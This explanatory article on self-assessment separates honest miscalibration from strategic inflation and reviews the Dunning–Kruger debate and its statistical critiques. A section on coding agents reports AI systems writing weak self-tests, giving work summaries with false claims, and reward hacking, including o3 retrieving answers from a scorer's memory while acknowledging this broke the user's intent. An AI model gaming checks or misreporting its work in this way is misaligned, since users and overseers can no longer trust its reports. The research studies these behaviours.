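# Honest miscalibration versus strategic inflation in self-assessment

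## What does it mean to rate yourself too highly?

A self-assessment is a judgement that a person or an AI system gives of its own ability or work. Students guess their exam marks, job applicants rate their own skills, and AI coding tools report whether the software they wrote works. Many of these judgements are too high. The assessor may have misjudged the work (honest miscalibration), or may know how good it is and overstate it because a higher rating benefits them (strategic inflation), and an observer may not be able to tell which has happened.

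Two students, Ana and Ben, sit the same exam. Before the marks come back, each tells the teacher to expect an 80 out of 100, but both score 50. Ana believes her prediction because she misread several questions and thinks she answered them well. Ben expects a 50 but says 80 because the teacher is about to pick students for an advanced class, and a confident student stands a better chance.

### Belief error and reporting gap

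Three numbers describe each student. Let p be the true performance, b the performance the student believes in, and r the performance the student reports. The overstatement r − p then splits into two parts:

r − p = (b − p) + (r − b)

The *belief error*, b − p, is the difference between what the student believes and the truth. The *reporting gap*, r − b, is the difference between what the student says and what the student believes. Ana has a belief error of 30 and no reporting gap, while Ben has a reporting gap of 30 and no belief error. Plenty of real cases are probably mixtures. For example, a third student, Cara, also scores 50, thinks she got 70, and tells the teacher 80.

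| Student | p | b | r | Belief error | Reporting gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 80 | 80 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Ben | 50 | 50 | 80 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Cara | 50 | 70 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The teacher learns r when the student speaks and p when the marks arrive, but never observes b. The gap of 30 is the sum of the belief error (b − p) and the deliberate inflation (r − b), so the teacher has one equation with two unknowns, and any value of b satisfies it. If b were 90, for example, the student would overestimate the mark by 40 and then understate that belief by 10 out of modesty.

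A total of zero doesn't prove honesty either. A student who scores 50, believes the score is 40 and reports 50 has accidentally reported the correct score while trying to mislead the teacher. The identity is only arithmetic and holds for everyone. It shows that r and p alone, however carefully measured, cannot distinguish Ana from Ben without independent evidence about b.

Incentives can also bias a person's sincere belief in a convenient direction (motivated belief). The incentive then causes an error in the belief, without any gap between what the person believes and what they report.

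### Too high compared with what?

The exam example compares the student's self-rating with their own score. Researchers have also used other standards and called all the results "overconfidence", which caused much confusion. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated three meanings. *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three. *Overplacement* is rating yourself too high relative to others, like a student who thinks she came top when half the class beat her. *Overprecision* is excess certainty. For example, when people are asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, they tend to give one that is far too narrow. By their count, roughly 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement.

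These errors don't go together as symptoms of one inflated self-image would. The same two researchers gave 82 students 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, some easy and some very hard, and asked them to estimate their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They paid for the estimates under a rule that made an honest best guess the most profitable answer, which helps push the reporting gap towards zero so that r can stand in for b. On the hard quizzes, the students overestimated their scores by 0.79 points on average but *under*placed themselves by 1.36 points, meaning they rated themselves too low relative to others. On the easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores by 0.22 points and overplaced themselves by 0.48. Only overprecision appeared throughout. The students' "90%" ranges, which actually averaged 90.5%, contained the true score 73.1% of the time.

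The explanation that Moore and Healy offer for the flip needs no vanity at all. A person who has just finished a quiz has a gut feeling y about the score, equal to the true score plus random error that averages zero. She also had an expectation m before she saw the questions. Since she knows her gut feeling is unreliable, she sensibly settles somewhere between the two:

estimate = w × m + (1 − w) × y

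Here w lies between 0 and 1, and it grows as the gut feeling gets noisier. The students expected about 5.36 before each quiz and scored 0.71 on average on the hard ones. A weight of 0.17 gives 0.17 × 5.36 + 0.83 × 0.71 = 1.50, which is the average score they thought they had got. The easy quizzes need a weight of only about 0.06, which makes sense because people can usually tell whether they know the capital of the United States. People know less about others' scores than about their own, so their guesses about others stay closer to the prior expectation. On a hard quiz, they therefore overestimate their own scores and overestimate other people's even more.

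The model's inventors admit that it does not explain overprecision. In the model, each person's estimate lies between their prior expectation and their actual score, so people who score below their expectation should on average guess too high, and people who score above it should guess too low. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people with low skill in a task overestimate their performance more than others do.

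In each of the three kinds, what people report about themselves can differ from what they believe. Ben could also have claimed to be top of the class, or to be certain of his mark, without believing either.

### Bias, noise and knowing which answers are wrong

A single overestimate is weak evidence that a person is overconfident. Suppose Ana sits four exams, scores 50 on each, and guesses 80, 20, 60 and 40. Her guesses are far off, but they average 50 because her errors are noise and cancel out. A classmate who also scores 50 each time but always guesses 60 has a steady bias of 10 and no noise. Yet anyone who saw only the first exam would think Ana was the overconfident one. A teacher who looks only at the students with the highest guesses can make the same mistake, because many of them will have guessed high by chance.

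Reports also contain noise. A student who believes their score is 76 and says "about 80" has a reporting gap of 4 but no strategy. The gap is strategic inflation only if it is deliberate and the student has something to gain from it.

*Calibration* is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives the example of someone who believes they got 75% of a set of face–name pairs correct, and did. But a person can be perfectly calibrated on average without knowing which of their answers are right. Suppose Dev and Eva each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly. Dev says he is 75% sure of every answer, so he is perfectly calibrated, but his confidence doesn't help anyone find his 25 mistakes. Eva says 95% for every answer she got right and 85% for every answer she got wrong. She is overconfident by 17.5 points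 on average, but anyone who rechecks the answers she rated 85% will find every mistake.

The simplest measure of what Eva has and Dev lacks is average confidence on correct answers minus average confidence on incorrect ones, which is 10 points for Eva and zero for Dev. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* calls this "discrimination". This ability is hard to measure well. Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that the usual correlations between confidence and accuracy are also affected by response biases, such as a general habit of giving high ratings.

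### Why the cause matters

Suppose the teacher wants better estimates next term. Ana needs information that moves b towards p, such as marked practice papers or model answers. Rewarding her for honesty would achieve nothing, since she is already honest. Ben already has the information, and he will stop saying 80 when it no longer benefits him, for instance if the teacher waits for the marks before choosing the class. Practice papers might even help him inflate his estimate, because knowing p exactly would give him a better idea of how far above it he can go before anybody objects.

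Confusing the two causes problems either way. If the teacher penalises Ana as a cheat, she may learn to report lower ratings without understanding her work any better. Ben will keep inflating his ratings if the teacher sends him to a study-skills workshop.

Ben and Ana also differ in what they can be blamed for. Ben said something he believed to be false in order to get something. Ana didn't lie, though she could be criticized for carelessness if she ignored an easy way to check her answers.

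### When the assessor writes the test

A coding agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that can read a software project, edit the files and run commands with little supervision. A *unit test* is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks its output against an expected result. For example, a test might give a sales-tax function 100 and check that it returns 120. When an agent writes both the code and the unit tests, it chooses the checks used to judge its own work, so "all tests pass" is a self-assessment.

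How reliable that report is depends on the tests. A *weak test* is one that faulty code can pass. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) describe a program whose specification required a command to accept several file paths. They planted a fault that made the program ignore the second path. One agent's test supplied two paths, checked both, and caught the fault; another agent's test checked only one and missed it. Across 165 applications, the best agent's tests caught 55.5% of the planted faults, although the same agent's code, written from the same specifications, passed 91.8% of the reference tests.

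A report based on weak tests is uninformative. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents build software features in stages, then ran hidden tests on the results. In 73.8% of stages, the agent finished with its own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of stages that ended with the agent's own tests failing. In the sense used for Dev and Eva, the agents' own test results discriminated very little between stages that passed the hidden tests and stages that failed them.

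The written summaries agents give users have a similar problem. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 of them against records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24%. The false claims often appear alongside real achievements. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong place, so the user's request was still unfulfilled.

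All of these figures compare r with p, so none of them shows whether the agent was in Ana's position or Ben's. An agent may write a weak test because it misunderstood the task, because its training rewarded such tests, or because it can tell that the test is weak and uses it anyway. *Reward hacking* usually means getting a high score in training or evaluation without doing the task as intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as satisfying the letter of a task without solving it as desired. Neither description requires the system to know what it is doing, so reward hacking is not the same as strategic inflation.

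The term b assumes that a program has beliefs, and *Truthful AI* (2021) left it unclear which beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to the language models of its day. Here, "belief" in an AI has a functional sense. It means what the system's other answers and actions show it can tell, and it implies nothing about inner experience. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested for belief in this sense. It put a model in a situation that gave it a reason to lie about a fact, then asked about the same fact three times with no pressure to deceive, and counted the answer as the model's belief only if it stayed consistent. Its accuracy measure compares belief with truth and its honesty measure compares statement with belief, which is the same split as in the identity above. Across 27 models, training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60),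 so the two did not rise together. However, the questions were about facts and not about the model's own work.

Sometimes the procedure finds no stable belief. When researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats honesty as "operationally undefined". In those cases, the overstatement cannot be divided into honest miscalibration and strategic inflation.

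In other cases the evidence about b is fairly direct. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory and returned it. When the evaluators asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. An older game-playing system that exploited its scoring rule could not have given such an answer, because it had no general knowledge of what its designers wanted. On some other tasks where o3 had gamed the score, however, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted.

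## Do the least skilled overrate themselves the most?

Ana expected an 80 and scored 50 because she couldn't see which of her answers were wrong. Kruger and Dunning (1999), two psychologists at Cornell University, suspected that this generally happens to people who are bad at a task. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, they gave undergraduates four tests and asked them afterwards how they compared with their fellow students. The students answered in percentiles, where 50 means average and 99 the very top.

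In the first test, on humour, students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and professional comedians' ratings served as the answer key. The second test had 20 logic questions from a preparation guide for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the third had 20 questions on English grammar, and the fourth had ten logic puzzles about cards. The table compares the average percentile of the lowest- and highest-scoring quarters with the percentile they guessed.

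| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: actual | Bottom quarter: guess | Top quarter: actual | Top quarter: guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 65 | 12 | 58 | – | – |
| LSAT logic | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

The top quarter on the jokes test also placed themselves too low, but Kruger and Dunning show the size of the gap only in a graph. Across the four studies, the bottom quarter overrated their ability by about 50 percentile points on average, and everyone else by about 6.

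Low scorers misjudged their own scores as well as their classmates. They thought they had got 14.2 LSAT questions right but had got 9.6, and on grammar they thought they had got 12.9 right but had got 9.2. On the card puzzles, they thought they had solved 5.5 out of ten but had solved 0.3.

The bottom quarter of students guessed too high for their scores, but in every row of the table with figures for both groups, they still guessed a lower rank than the top quarter did. The closest to an exception was the number of LSAT questions students thought they had got right, where the bottom quarter guessed 14.2 and the top quarter 14.0, effectively a tie with 11 students in one group and 13 in the other. The popular version of this finding goes further than the data. *Skill and self-knowledge*, a paper that disputes Kruger and Dunning's explanation, gives that version as "stupid people are too stupid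 to know they are stupid", and many people take it to mean that the ignorant are more confident than the experts.

It is also wrong to call the participants "stupid." They were students at a selective university, and "incompetent" in the paper means only less competent than one's peers at a particular task.

### The double burden

Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar, for example, can break it, reread the sentence and find nothing wrong. People call this the double-burden (or dual-burden) account because the missing knowledge causes both the mistake and the failure to notice it.

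The argument so far implies only that poor performers will judge themselves badly, and their guesses could as easily be too low as too high. They tend to guess too high because people usually pick the answer that looks best to them, so a wrong answer looks right to the person who chose it. A student who counts the answers that look right will therefore get too high a total, and the more answers are wrong, the larger the overcount can be.

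The account also implies that poor performers are bad at judging other people's work. To test this, Kruger and Dunning invited the bottom and top quarters of the grammar study back some weeks later and had each student grade five classmates' tests. The grades the top students gave correlated 0.66 on average with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. Even after seeing a fair sample of better work, the bottom students did not lower their ratings of themselves.

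The double-burden explanation should not hold for every task, as the researchers who proposed it acknowledge. A golfer can know exactly how to play a shot, play it badly, and see that it failed. People also don't overrate themselves at tasks they have no idea how to begin, such as translating Slovenian proverbs. The explanation applies where doing the work mostly requires knowing how to judge it, and where a person knows enough to produce a plausible answer.

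### What ten minutes of training did

If missing knowledge causes the overestimate, supplying that knowledge should shrink it. The card-puzzle study tested this. A typical puzzle shows four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and gives the rule that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The student has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, since an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break it. A student who turns over A and 7 instead, because the rule mentions vowels and odd numbers, can get puzzle after puzzle wrong without noticing.

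All 140 students took the test and rated themselves. Half of them then spent about ten minutes on a packet that taught a method for such puzzles, while the other half did an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each of their own answers right or wrong and rated themselves again.

Among the bottom quarter, the 19 students who got the training lowered their estimated score from 5.3 correct answers to 1.0, and their estimated rank on the test from the 51st percentile to the 32nd. The 18 who got no training kept their estimated rank at the 55th percentile and raised their estimated score from 5.8 to 6.3. Purely statistical explanations like those critics later offered do not predict this difference, because the test was already over and nobody's score had changed.

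This is good evidence that knowledge of a task lets people see their own errors in it, but weaker evidence that a lack of knowledge explains the whole overestimate, because the trained students still placed themselves about 20 percentile points too high. The packet also worked almost like an answer key, in a task where, unlike in most skills, a single misunderstanding can spoil every answer.

The measure of self-insight also has a problem. Kruger and Dunning counted how many of their own ten answers each student correctly marked as right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, trained students averaged 9.3 and untrained students 3.5. Kruger and Dunning then showed that this marking score predicted how much students overrated themselves, and took that as evidence for the mechanism. But a student who got nothing right and claims six correct answers will mark four of the ten correctly. The bottom quarter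 got almost nothing right, so their marking score is nearly ten minus their overestimate, and we should expect one to predict the other.

### Why top scorers place themselves too low

According to Kruger and Dunning, top scorers make a different mistake. They find the test manageable, assume everyone else does too, and so underestimate how unusual their scores are. Psychologists call this a false-consensus effect. On the grammar test, the top quarter guessed their own score almost exactly (16.9 against a true 16.4) but placed themselves in the 70th percentile instead of the 89th. After grading five classmates' tests, they raised their percentile guess but not their score estimate, as we would expect if their error was about other people.

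The picture is less clean on the LSAT questions, where the top quarter also underestimated their own scores by about three questions.

Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Why the unskilled are unaware*, compared the two kinds of error with a "what if" calculation. (Dunning and Kruger were both on this team, so it is not an independent check.) They pooled three of the 1999 studies with a new one and worked out how students turn scores into ranks:

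guessed percentile = constant + B₁ × (guess of own score) + B₂ × (guess of average score) + error

With scores in percent, B₁ averaged about 1.00 and B₂ about −0.56. Each extra point students thought they had scored raised their guessed rank by about one percentile point, and each extra point they credited to the average student lowered it by about half a point. The researchers then replaced a student's guesses with the true figures, one at a time, to see how the guessed rank would have changed.

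Students in the bottom quarter guessed on average that they were in the 58th percentile, but they belonged in the 13th. If the formula uses their true score instead of their estimate of it, the calculated guess falls to the 28th percentile. If it instead uses the true class average, the calculated guess rises to the 63rd, because these students had also overestimated their classmates. Most of their error therefore came from misjudging their own scores. Top students underestimated their own scores by about 6 points out of 100 and overestimated the class average by 13.

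One pattern in these figures doesn't fit the double burden very well. The bottom quarter thought they had got 66% of the questions right and that the average student had got 70%, yet they ranked themselves above the middle. Something besides failure to spot wrong answers must be raising their percentile guesses.

### Exams, debates and a hundred dollars

Undergraduates doing puzzles for course credit may not try very hard to rate themselves accurately, so Ehrlinger and colleagues also studied people doing familiar tasks who had some experience of how they usually did. They asked 124 students to estimate their results straight after a course exam. The bottom quarter put themselves in the 61st percentile but were in the 15th. At a debating tournament where nobody learned the results until six rounds were over, the bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their debates but had won 22%. The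 best debaters also overestimated their wins, guessing 95% when they had won 77%, though they estimated the judges' ratings of them almost perfectly.

All of this still leaves open whether low scorers believe what they say. They have the most to be embarrassed about, and might know perfectly well that they did badly and prefer not to admit it. Three further experiments gave people a reason to be accurate:

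- At a shooting competition, 46 gun owners took a ten-question test of firearms knowledge and safety. Some could double their $5 fee if their average confidence came within 5% of their actual score.
- In a laboratory, 57 students took a logic test. Some then heard that they would get $100 for guessing their score exactly, and the experimenter showed them a small pile of hundred-dollar bills.
- Another 42 students took a logic test, some of them expecting a professor to interview them afterwards about the reasons for their answers.

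None of the incentives made people more accurate. Nobody won the $100, and only two students came close enough for a smaller prize. In the first and third experiments, there were signs that the incentive made poor performers *more* overconfident.

The payments were meant to reduce the reporting gap, r − b, from the exam example. Low scorers who privately knew how they had done could have earned money by reporting it, which should have shrunk their overestimates. The overestimates didn't shrink, so these people probably believed the inflated numbers they gave, like Ana rather than Ben.

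However, the bottom quarter in each experiment had only 8 to 16 people, divided between those with an incentive and those without, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect. These people also had little to gain by exaggerating, beyond looking good to a stranger, so the result is weak evidence of what low scorers would do in a job interview.

Payment also can't rule out motivated belief. If people have already convinced themselves that they did well, they will sincerely report that belief and lose the $100. *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It* (Kim, Chiu and Bregant, 2015) offers some evidence that this happens. People solved visual puns, and only afterward did the researchers vary how much the task seemed to reflect on them personally. When it seemed to matter less, poor performers overrated themselves less. Because the puns were already finished, a difference in skill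 is an unlikely explanation. Sincere belief influenced by vanity fits both this result and the payment experiments better than a deliberate attempt to impress the researchers does. If people had been exaggerating on purpose, money should have had some effect in those experiments.

### When an AI helps with the answers

The double-burden explanation depends on the same person producing the answer and judging it. When people work with a chatbot, the chatbot produces much of the answer.

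Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 LSAT logic problems and required them to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per problem (*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, 2024, later published in a journal as *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser*). Participants averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 9.5 among 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier experiment, but on average they thought they had got 16.5. They were also poor at telling which answers were wrong, with average confidence of 82 out of 100 on correct answers and 77 on incorrect ones. People who knew more about the technology tended to overestimate themselves more, though the correlation was weak (0.21).

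A second experiment, with 452 people, added its own comparison group without AI and paid participants for accurate self-assessment. The pattern was the same, so paying for accuracy did not remove the overestimate here either.

Whether the first experiment shows the Dunning–Kruger effect depends on how the data are analyzed. The lowest-scoring group averaged 10.8 questions correct and guessed 15.3, an overestimate of 4.5. The highest-scoring group averaged 16 and guessed 17.7, an overestimate of 1.7. This still looks like the usual pattern. The effect disappeared only when Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates a general tendency to guess high from random noise in people's guesses. The same model did find the effect in the earlier data from people working without AI.

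This need not mean that AI gave weak reasoners better insight into themselves. ChatGPT averaged 13.7 on the problems by itself, and participants' scores bunched around that figure. The scores may therefore reflect the chatbot's skill more than the participants', which makes them a weaker measure of participants' own skill to compare with self-ratings. Participants may also have overestimated their own results because they overrated ChatGPT. Asked afterwards how many problems it would have solved alone, they said 17.7 on average, about four too many.

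*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews this and related work and rejects the common claim that AI simply makes the Dunning–Kruger effect worse. Koch argues that AI improves what people produce faster than it improves what they understand, and that people then judge their ability by what they produce. Two experiments in the review suggest how this happens. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations from a chatbot made 301 participants more confident in its answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was no longer present.

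## Is the Dunning–Kruger effect a statistical artifact?

Kruger and Dunning's bottom quarters placed themselves about 50 percentile points too high. Since 2002, critics have argued that a graph like theirs would appear even if the worst students were no worse than the best at judging themselves. The dispute tends to run three claims together:

- People with low scores overestimate themselves.
- They overestimate themselves by more than random error and a general optimism, shared by everyone, would produce.
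- They do so because they lack the knowledge to see their own mistakes.

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that low scorers overestimate themselves. They disagree about whether the size of the error needs a special explanation and, if so, whether missing knowledge is that explanation.

### How equal insight can produce the pattern

People's self-ratings follow their performance only loosely, and on many tasks they lean optimistic. Those two facts are enough to draw the famous graph.

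Put performance and self-ratings on a common scale, where 0 is the average performance and one unit is one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). Let z be a person's performance and s the person's self-rating. If a straight line relates the two, then

s = m + ρz + e

Here m is an upward shift that is the same for everybody, and e is random error that averages zero at every level of skill. The slope ρ of the best-fitting line equals the correlation between self-rating and performance because the two have the same spread. It would be 1 if self-ratings followed performance exactly and 0 if they were unrelated to it.

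If scores follow a bell curve, the bottom quarter has an average z of about −1.27. With ρ = 0.3 and m = 0.4, its average self-rating is 0.4 − 0.3 × 1.27 = 0.02, which is the 51st percentile, although the group's actual average is about the 12th percentile.

| Quarter | Average z | Average self-rating | Self-rating as a percentile | True average percentile | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | −1.27 | 0.02 | 51 | 12.5 | +38 |
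| Second | −0.32 | 0.30 | 62 | 37.5 | +24 |
| Third | 0.32 | 0.50 | 69 | 62.5 | +7 |
| Top | 1.27 | 0.78 | 78 | 87.5 | −9 |

Everyone in this model, whatever their skill, has the same optimism and the same amount of random error, yet the bottom quarter greatly overestimates its rank and the top quarter slightly underestimates it. The bottom quarters in Kruger and Dunning's studies guessed somewhat higher than the model predicts, between the 53rd and 62nd percentiles, but a slightly smaller ρ and a larger m would close most of the gap.

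Subtracting z from both sides shows why this happens:

s − z = m − (1 − ρ)z + e

Whenever ρ is below 1, the average error falls as performance rises. With these numbers it reaches zero at z = 0.4/0.7 = 0.57, or about the 72nd percentile. On average, people below that point overrate themselves and people above it underrate themselves. This is an example of *regression to the mean*. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other. Very tall parents, for example, tend to have children who are tall but shorter than they are.

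A correlation of 0.3 between self-rated ability and measured performance is realistic. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses, which each pool the results of many earlier studies, and found an average correlation of 0.29.

The shift m is also well documented, and psychologists call it the *better-than-average effect*. Gaze (2023), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is the idea that incompetent people are the last*, cites research in which 93% of Americans thought they drove better than average. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, mention a survey of engineers in which 42% put their own work in the top 5%. The average percentile in any group is 50 by definition, so if the average guess is higher, the group as a whole overrates itself.

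### Harder tasks move the error to the top

Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, were the first to make this case against Kruger and Dunning. (Joachim Krueger and Justin Kruger are different people.) Krueger and Mueller repeated the experiment and found that none of the third variables they tested, such as insight into one's own problem-solving, linked low scores to inflated ratings. When they statistically removed either regression to the mean or the better-than-average effect, the low scorers' errors were no longer larger than the high scorers'.

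Kruger and Dunning replied in the same journal that these tests were too unreliable and that the third variables were poor measures of insight. They also pointed to their training experiment, which produced a result that regression to the mean can't explain.

Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) found a better way to test the two explanations against each other. If optimism and random error produce the pattern, a task that makes people pessimistic about their rank should reverse it. With m set to −0.4 and ρ kept at 0.3, the bottom quarter rates itself at the 22nd percentile, only 9 points too high, while the top quarter rates itself at the 49th, 38 points too low, which makes the skilled look unaware.

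Across 12 tasks in three studies by Burson and colleagues, the best and worst performers were about equally accurate about their rank on moderately difficult tasks, and the best performers were less accurate than the worst on harder ones. Burson and colleagues called their explanation "noise plus bias", meaning random error plus a general shift in people's estimates. The explanation fits Moore and Healy's finding that people place themselves below others on hard quizzes.

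Kruger and Dunning can explain some of this. They always held that top scorers misjudge how other people perform, and a top scorer who struggles with a hard test may wrongly assume that everyone else found it easier. But the double burden doesn't explain why weak performers would judge their own rank better on a harder test. According to the noise-plus-bias explanation, their judgment doesn't improve; they guess low on a hard test, and their rank happens to be low.

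### A graph made from random numbers

Gaze and colleagues tested the argument on 1,154 simulated people. A computer gave each one a random test score and, independently, a random self-rating between 1 and 100. They then sorted these people into quarters by score, as Kruger and Dunning had done. Since the ratings were random, every quarter rated itself at about 50 on average. The bottom quarter outperformed only 12.5% of the group on average, so it appeared to overestimate itself by 37.5 points "without any humans involved", as Gaze puts it.

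This is the model above with ρ = 0 and m = 0. It shows that the quarter-by-quarter graph is poor evidence for a special deficit among the unskilled. But the simulation's top quarter underestimates itself by 37.5 points, as much as the bottom quarter overestimates itself, while Kruger and Dunning's top quarters were off by much less. Reproducing that asymmetry requires a nonzero m.

The simulation also doesn't show that people judge themselves well, because none of its fictional people know anything about their own ability. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, discuss a real case that comes close. In an earlier study by another team, 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid-19 and rated their own knowledge out of 10. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, but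 people at every level rated themselves at about 7. Subtracting the quiz scores from these near-constant ratings produces the Dunning–Kruger effect.

Gaze's evidence that weak students judge themselves well comes from a different study, by Edward Nuhfer and colleagues. Students took a 25-question test of scientific literacy and marked each answer "nailed it", "not sure" or "no idea". In the bottom quarter, 16.5% significantly overestimated their score and 3.9% significantly underestimated it, while nearly 80% came reasonably close. Rating each question as you go is probably easier than guessing your rank among strangers, which may explain why these students did better.

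Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, objects that Nuhfer's team collected fine-grained ratings and then lumped people into crude categories, such as more or less than 20 points overconfident. The objection is fair, because a student who scores 30% and expects 45% would count as a good judge under that cutoff. Even with these wide categories, large errors in the bottom quarter were overestimates about four times as often as underestimates.

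### Taking luck out of the score

Part of any test score is luck. Suppose a student who usually gets 60 expects a 60, has a bad day and gets 50. The low score puts her in a lower group and also makes her guess look 10 points too high. A student who has a lucky day moves into a higher group and seems to have underestimated himself. In The Psychologist's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, McIntosh and Della Sala call this "double dipping", because researchers use one score both to rank people and to measure their errors.

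A second, independent measure of skill solves this problem. Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017) asked economics students to predict their result on a course exam, and estimated the students' skill from their grades in earlier courses. Luck on the day of the exam doesn't affect earlier grades, so it doesn't distort the comparison. The less skilled students were still more overconfident, although the relationship was weaker than in the uncorrected figures.

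Dunning opens his reply to McIntosh and Della Sala with this study. He adds that in 2002 and 2008 he and his colleagues corrected their own data for unreliable tests, and that the effect remained "quite robust".

So luck on the test can't fully explain the effect. But these corrections weaken the statistical explanation much less than Dunning implies. Luck multiplies a correlation by the square root of the test's reliability (roughly, how well two versions of the test agree). If the reliability is 0.75, a correlation of 0.30 between self-ratings and scores means a correlation of 0.30/√0.75 = 0.35 between self-ratings and the underlying skill. In the model, people in the bottom quarter for *skill* would then rate themselves at 0.4 − 0.35 × 1.27 = −0.04, which is the 48th percentile instead of the 51st.

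The correction therefore leaves the effect almost unchanged in a population constructed so that nobody is unusually bad at judging their own skill. This happens because most of the noise is in the self-ratings, and a better measure of skill does not reduce that noise.

### The ends of the scale

Magnus and Peresetsky think the Dunning–Kruger effect arises entirely because test scores have a minimum and a maximum. A student who is going to score 97 out of 100 can underestimate that score by many points but overestimate it by at most 3, and the reverse is true for a student who is going to score 3. Errors in students' predictions therefore tend to make strong students look underconfident and weak students look overconfident.

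Magnus and Peresetsky used predictions from 665 economics students in Moscow. After the first half of a statistics exam and before seeing the second, each student predicted their total mark out of 100, earning a bonus point if the prediction was within 3 marks of the result. In their model, a prediction equals the student's actual mark plus random error, but is kept between 0 and 100. Because of this limit, average predictions are too high for students with marks near the bottom of the scale and too low for those near the top. Magnus and Peresetsky report that the model fits the data almost perfectly and conclude that there is "no need for a psychological explanation".

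Few of these students were close to 0 or 100, where the limits of the scale surely matter. Their average mark was about 40, only 14% scored above 60, and the gaps between their predicted and actual marks had a standard deviation of about 13. For students heading for 30, random error of that size would almost never push a prediction down to zero, and the floor would raise their average prediction by less than half a point.

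To get the near-perfect fit, Magnus and Peresetsky also had to let the random error grow to about 30 points, more than twice what the students showed. When they estimated the error in the usual way, they got about 13 points, and the model fitted the stronger students poorly. The ends of the scale probably contribute to the Dunning–Kruger effect, especially when people guess percentiles and those in the bottom quarter have little room to underestimate themselves, but they don't seem to explain it alone.

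### Does the line bend?

If unskilled people have unusually poor insight, their self-ratings should follow their ability less closely than other people's do. Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, define the effect as a correlation between measured and self-assessed ability that is higher among more able people. In the equation above, ρ would then vary with ability.

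Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for this in 929 people, comparing their measured IQ with how intelligent they thought they were. They used two tests:

- The Glejser test checks for scatter. Fit a line to everyone's self-ratings, measure how far each person falls from it in either direction, and correlate that distance with IQ. If the guesses of less intelligent people were wilder, the correlation would be negative. It was −0.05, which is practically zero.
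- The linearity test checks for a bend. If the least able had no idea where they stood, the line would be nearly flat at the low end and steeper further up. The data showed a straight line.

Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, found a problem with the scale behind this apparently strong evidence against a special deficit. Participants had marked one of 25 boxes to show how their intelligence compared with other people's. Gignac and Zajenkowski converted the boxes to IQ points in equal steps of five, from 40 to 160. Somebody who ticked box 20 therefore got a self-rated IQ of 135, which is the 99th percentile. Hiller thinks such a person more likely meant "better than about 80% of people", which is an IQ of about 112.

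The choice of conversion matters because the original one produces smaller errors at the bottom and larger errors at the top than Hiller's does. Someone with a true IQ of 84.5 who ticks box 10 is off by half a point under the original conversion and by 11.5 points under Hiller's. Someone with a true IQ of 115.5 who ticks box 23 is off by 34.5 points under the original and by 3.5 under Hiller's. Hiller concedes that nobody has checked what the participants had in mind, and did not reanalyze the data. But we can't conclude much from a test for a straight line when the spacing of the scale is a guess.

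Both tests can rule out a deficit concentrated among the least skilled, but not one that shrinks gradually as skill rises. If missing knowledge made people's overestimates grow steadily as skill fell, the result would be a straight line with a shallow slope, which neither test could distinguish from ordinary regression.

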